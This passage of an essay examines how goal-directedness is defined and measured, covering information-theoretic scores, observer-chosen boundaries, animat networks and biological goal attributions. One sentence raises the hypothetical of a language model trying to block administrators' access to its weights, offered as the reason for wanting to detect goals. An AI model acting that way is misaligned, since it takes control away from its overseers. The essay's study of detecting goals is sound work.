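For a mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, like the walker, the first average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice between two directions gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The score distinguishes the walker from the device that steps right four times in five if B is on each side equally often. The device then moves towards B only half the time, so it scores 0. If B is always on the right, both score 0.19. The score therefore depends on the situations in which the observer measures it.

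In the *E. coli* tracks that Lee and McShea analysed, about 52% of half-second moves went up the gradient. Treating each move as an independent choice between up and down, which is a simplification, gives a score of roughly 0.0008 per move, less than a two-hundredth of the walker's. The scores add up over a series of decisions, and MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. On average, the evidence from 2,500 bacterial moves would favour a climbing policy over a random one by about 7 to 1.

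A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and they note that such scores could be made negative. A negative sign would distinguish avoidance from approach, but it would also rule out by definition an agent that pursues a goal and bungles it, which is the case Armstrong and Mindermann worried about.

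The score is always zero for a goal the agent can't affect, as it should be. If the observer doesn't know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues search a set of possible goals for the one with the highest score. Adding goals to the set can't lower the highest score and may raise it, so a high score from a very large set means less than the same score for a goal chosen in advance.

### Choosing where the agent ends

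Before comparing these descriptions, an observer has to decide what counts as the agent. Samengo argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that this choice can determine whether there is a goal at all. She starts from the idea that goal-directed behaviour leads from many possible starting states to a few final ones, as when a football ends up in the goal from anywhere on the pitch. In physics, this narrowing is a fall in entropy, which roughly measures how many detailed states a system might be in. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about the starting state must move elsewhere.

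Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Wherever the molecules start, they all end up on the left, so an observer who looks only at the gas could say the gas wants to shrink. But the demon has to remember what it did with each molecule. If the observer counts the demon and its memory as part of the system, the entropy stays constant and the goal disappears.

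Samengo concludes that purposeful agents don't exist in themselves and are mental constructs of observers. The example of the demon and the gas supports a weaker conclusion, that the observer chooses the boundary but not what happens inside it. Once someone chooses to look at the gas alone, it is a fact that the gas ends up on the left and that it wouldn't do so without the demon.

A boundary chosen after the event is more suspect. Samengo says that species seem to improve because we leave out those that failed. The bacterial plasticity scores had a similar weakness, because they counted only the cells that reached the finishing line.

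A fall in entropy is also too weak a sign of a goal. A cup of tea loses entropy as it cools, and it reaches room temperature from many starting temperatures, but hardly anyone would say that it is trying to. Samengo explains that observers attribute a purpose when doing so makes prediction easier, but not when the source of the order is obvious and easy to include in their model. If the demon stopped working on weekends, for example, "the gas wants to shrink" would start to fail as a description, and the observer would need a better model. She also grants that the tree of life develops whether or not anyone interprets it, so attributing a goal depends partly on the world as well as on the observer.

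Changing the agent's boundary can also change which goal an observer finds, as it did when the agent included natural selection as well as the cell.

### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to the idea of any objective measure of goal-directedness. Their practical concern is language models, such as whether an engineer could tell that a model was trying to block administrators' access to its weights, but most of their arguments use the mouse as their example.

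An agent's goal might be this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or just to claim it. Similarly, a tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a detail to a goal gives a new goal that may fit the agent's behaviour so far just as well.

Any finite set of observations has this limit, but an experimenter can test many of the details. Replacing the cheese with another piece, for example, tests whether the mouse wants that particular piece. Some questions will always be untested, and for a simple agent some may have no answer. If nothing inside a mouse responds differently to two kinds of cheese, there is no reason to think it wants one rather than the other, and a description that names one kind is more detailed than the mouse's goal.

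Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a grid with no cheese. All strategies are then equally good, so they argue that random wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese, which makes the definition behind the score too permissive. In fact both behaviours score zero, so wandering does not count as pursuing a goal. The problem is that a mouse searching hard for the missing cheese also scores zero. Measuring again with the cheese put back shows how the mouse behaves when cheese is present, not how it searches without it.

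A second mouse makes the calculation much harder. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, an observer has to model each one's reasoning about the other. There are soon too many possibilities to calculate. This casts doubt on whether anyone can measure goal-directedness in complicated settings, but not on whether the mice have goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether an agent's goal can be identified by looking inside the agent. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal.

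The experiment shows only that these classifiers couldn't read a network's task from its raw weights. The weights determine what the network does, so anyone could discover its task by running it on a few examples. Biologists understood *E. coli* by removing proteins and watching what changed, which is a much better method than sorting cells by a list of their contents.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other argument about internal states is stronger. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, and its brain might contain nothing more specific than this cue. *E. coli* is similar when it follows an attractant that usually accompanies food. An observer could discover which sign such an agent follows by examining its insides, but would have to study its surroundings or history to learn what the sign usually leads to.

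### Two networks that behave alike

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, accepts that observers find goals useful for describing behaviour, but asks what it would take for a goal to matter to the agent itself. She describes simulated creatures, or "animats", that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each has two sensors, two motors and up to four other elements, which work as on-off switches. In the first generation, these elements were not connected to each other.

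After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 separate populations had produced animats that performed the task perfectly. In six of the 13, the networks had recurrent connections, so signals could travel in a loop. In the other seven, signals travelled only from the sensors towards the motors.

"It tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes both kinds perfectly. Albantakis argues that we learn about the selection rule and the observer from this description, but not about what anything means to the animat. An observer could also look for information about the blocks inside the network. She rejects this test too, because the observer has to choose which features of the world to look for, and finding information about them doesn't show that the network uses it.

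Her own argument starts from the claim that anything that matters to a system must make a difference within it. For a goal to matter to the system *as a whole*, she argues, the system must be a whole. Its parts must affect one another, so that it has a boundary of its own and not just one that an observer has drawn. In a network without loops, at least one part affects others without being affected by them. On her view, such a network is only a series of switches, so it has no goals of its own, however well it performs.

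The recurrent animats meet this condition in a very small way. In the one she examines, the two elements between the sensors and the motors affect each other and form a minimal unit. She treats integration as necessary for an agent to have its own goals, but not sufficient. She doesn't claim that this unit has goals, and writes that the animats are still a long way from agents that do.

The argument relies on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how much a system's parts constrain one another. The measure, Φ (phi), is zero for any network without loops. Someone who doesn't accept the theory can agree that a looped network is more unified and still ask why this unity should determine whether a system has goals. Φ also doesn't indicate which goal a system has.

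Attributing goals to the most integrated part of a system could give odd results in *E. coli*. CheA and methylation affect each other in a loop. If this loop turned out to be the most integrated part of the cell, it would be the best candidate for having goals of its own, and the motors would be outside it. But the loop only returns CheA's activity to its usual level. The behaviour that people describe as seeking food also requires the motors and the surrounding gradient.

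Albantakis concedes that a network without loops could in principle perform any task, given enough elements and time. If someone replaced an animat's looped network with an equivalent one without loops, its behaviour would stay the same, but on her account it could no longer have goals of its own. No behavioural test could detect this loss. Someone who inspected the network could see that the wiring had changed, but this wouldn't show that having goals depends on the wiring.

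She reports that loops have practical advantages. The two kinds did equally well in the simple task, but in a harder one that required more memory, the animats evolved more integrated networks, probably because loops can do the same work with fewer elements. This explains why complex agents might tend to have loops, but not why goals should require them.

### Fact, bias or heuristic

Okasha (2022) argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that biologists use goal attributions in three ways, and that whether an attribution states a fact depends on how it is being used.

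The broadest sense of goal-directedness covers every process that reliably reaches an endpoint, from a salmon's migration to a tadpole's development into a frog. Mayr and Nagel both assumed that these processes share an objective property and disagreed only about how to define it. Okasha doubts this. The mechanisms have little in common, and knowing how a salmon finds its stream doesn't help explain how a salamander regrows a leg. People are also prone to see purposes where there are none, so perhaps all these processes share is that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim. He thinks goal-directedness could still be an objective property if the processes shared some internal feature, most plausibly a state that represents the endpoint and helps bring it about. *E. coli* has no known state of this kind for reaching food.

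Biologists also attribute goals to animals to explain their behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks such explanations are probably true of some animals, since they are true of people, and other animals have similar brains and share our ancestry. He considers the contingency test too strict, because an animal might act on simple beliefs and desires without being able to learn how its actions cause rewards.

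In other cases, the observer's description is mistaken. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seem to plan the route in advance. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines in view. An observer who assumed the spider had a plan would have had less reason to look for that rule.

Okasha adds that if really having beliefs and desires differs from behaving in every way as if one had them, no behavioural experiment could reveal the difference. The same applies to Albantakis's two kinds of animat. But the spider example shows that many mistaken attributions are easier to expose, because the supposed plan and the actual rule would produce different behaviour in the right experiment.

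Finally, evolutionary biologists say that an organism "wants" whatever its behaviour evolved to achieve. They can say that a worker bee eats other workers' eggs because it "wants" the queen's offspring to be reared instead, without believing that the bee has this desire. Okasha defends the practice because it captures the fact that an organism's traits mostly serve a single end, its own reproductive success. He calls this unity of purpose, and a list of the traits' functions would miss it.

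An animal lacks unity of purpose when some of its behaviour serves another organism's goal. When a parasite called the liver fluke infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, but a biologist would not find any reason of the ant's own for climbing.

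The receptors, methylation system and flagella of *E. coli* usually work together to help it reach places where it can grow, so "it is looking for food" usefully summarises why the cell climbs gradients. But this description doesn't help predict when the cell will next tumble.
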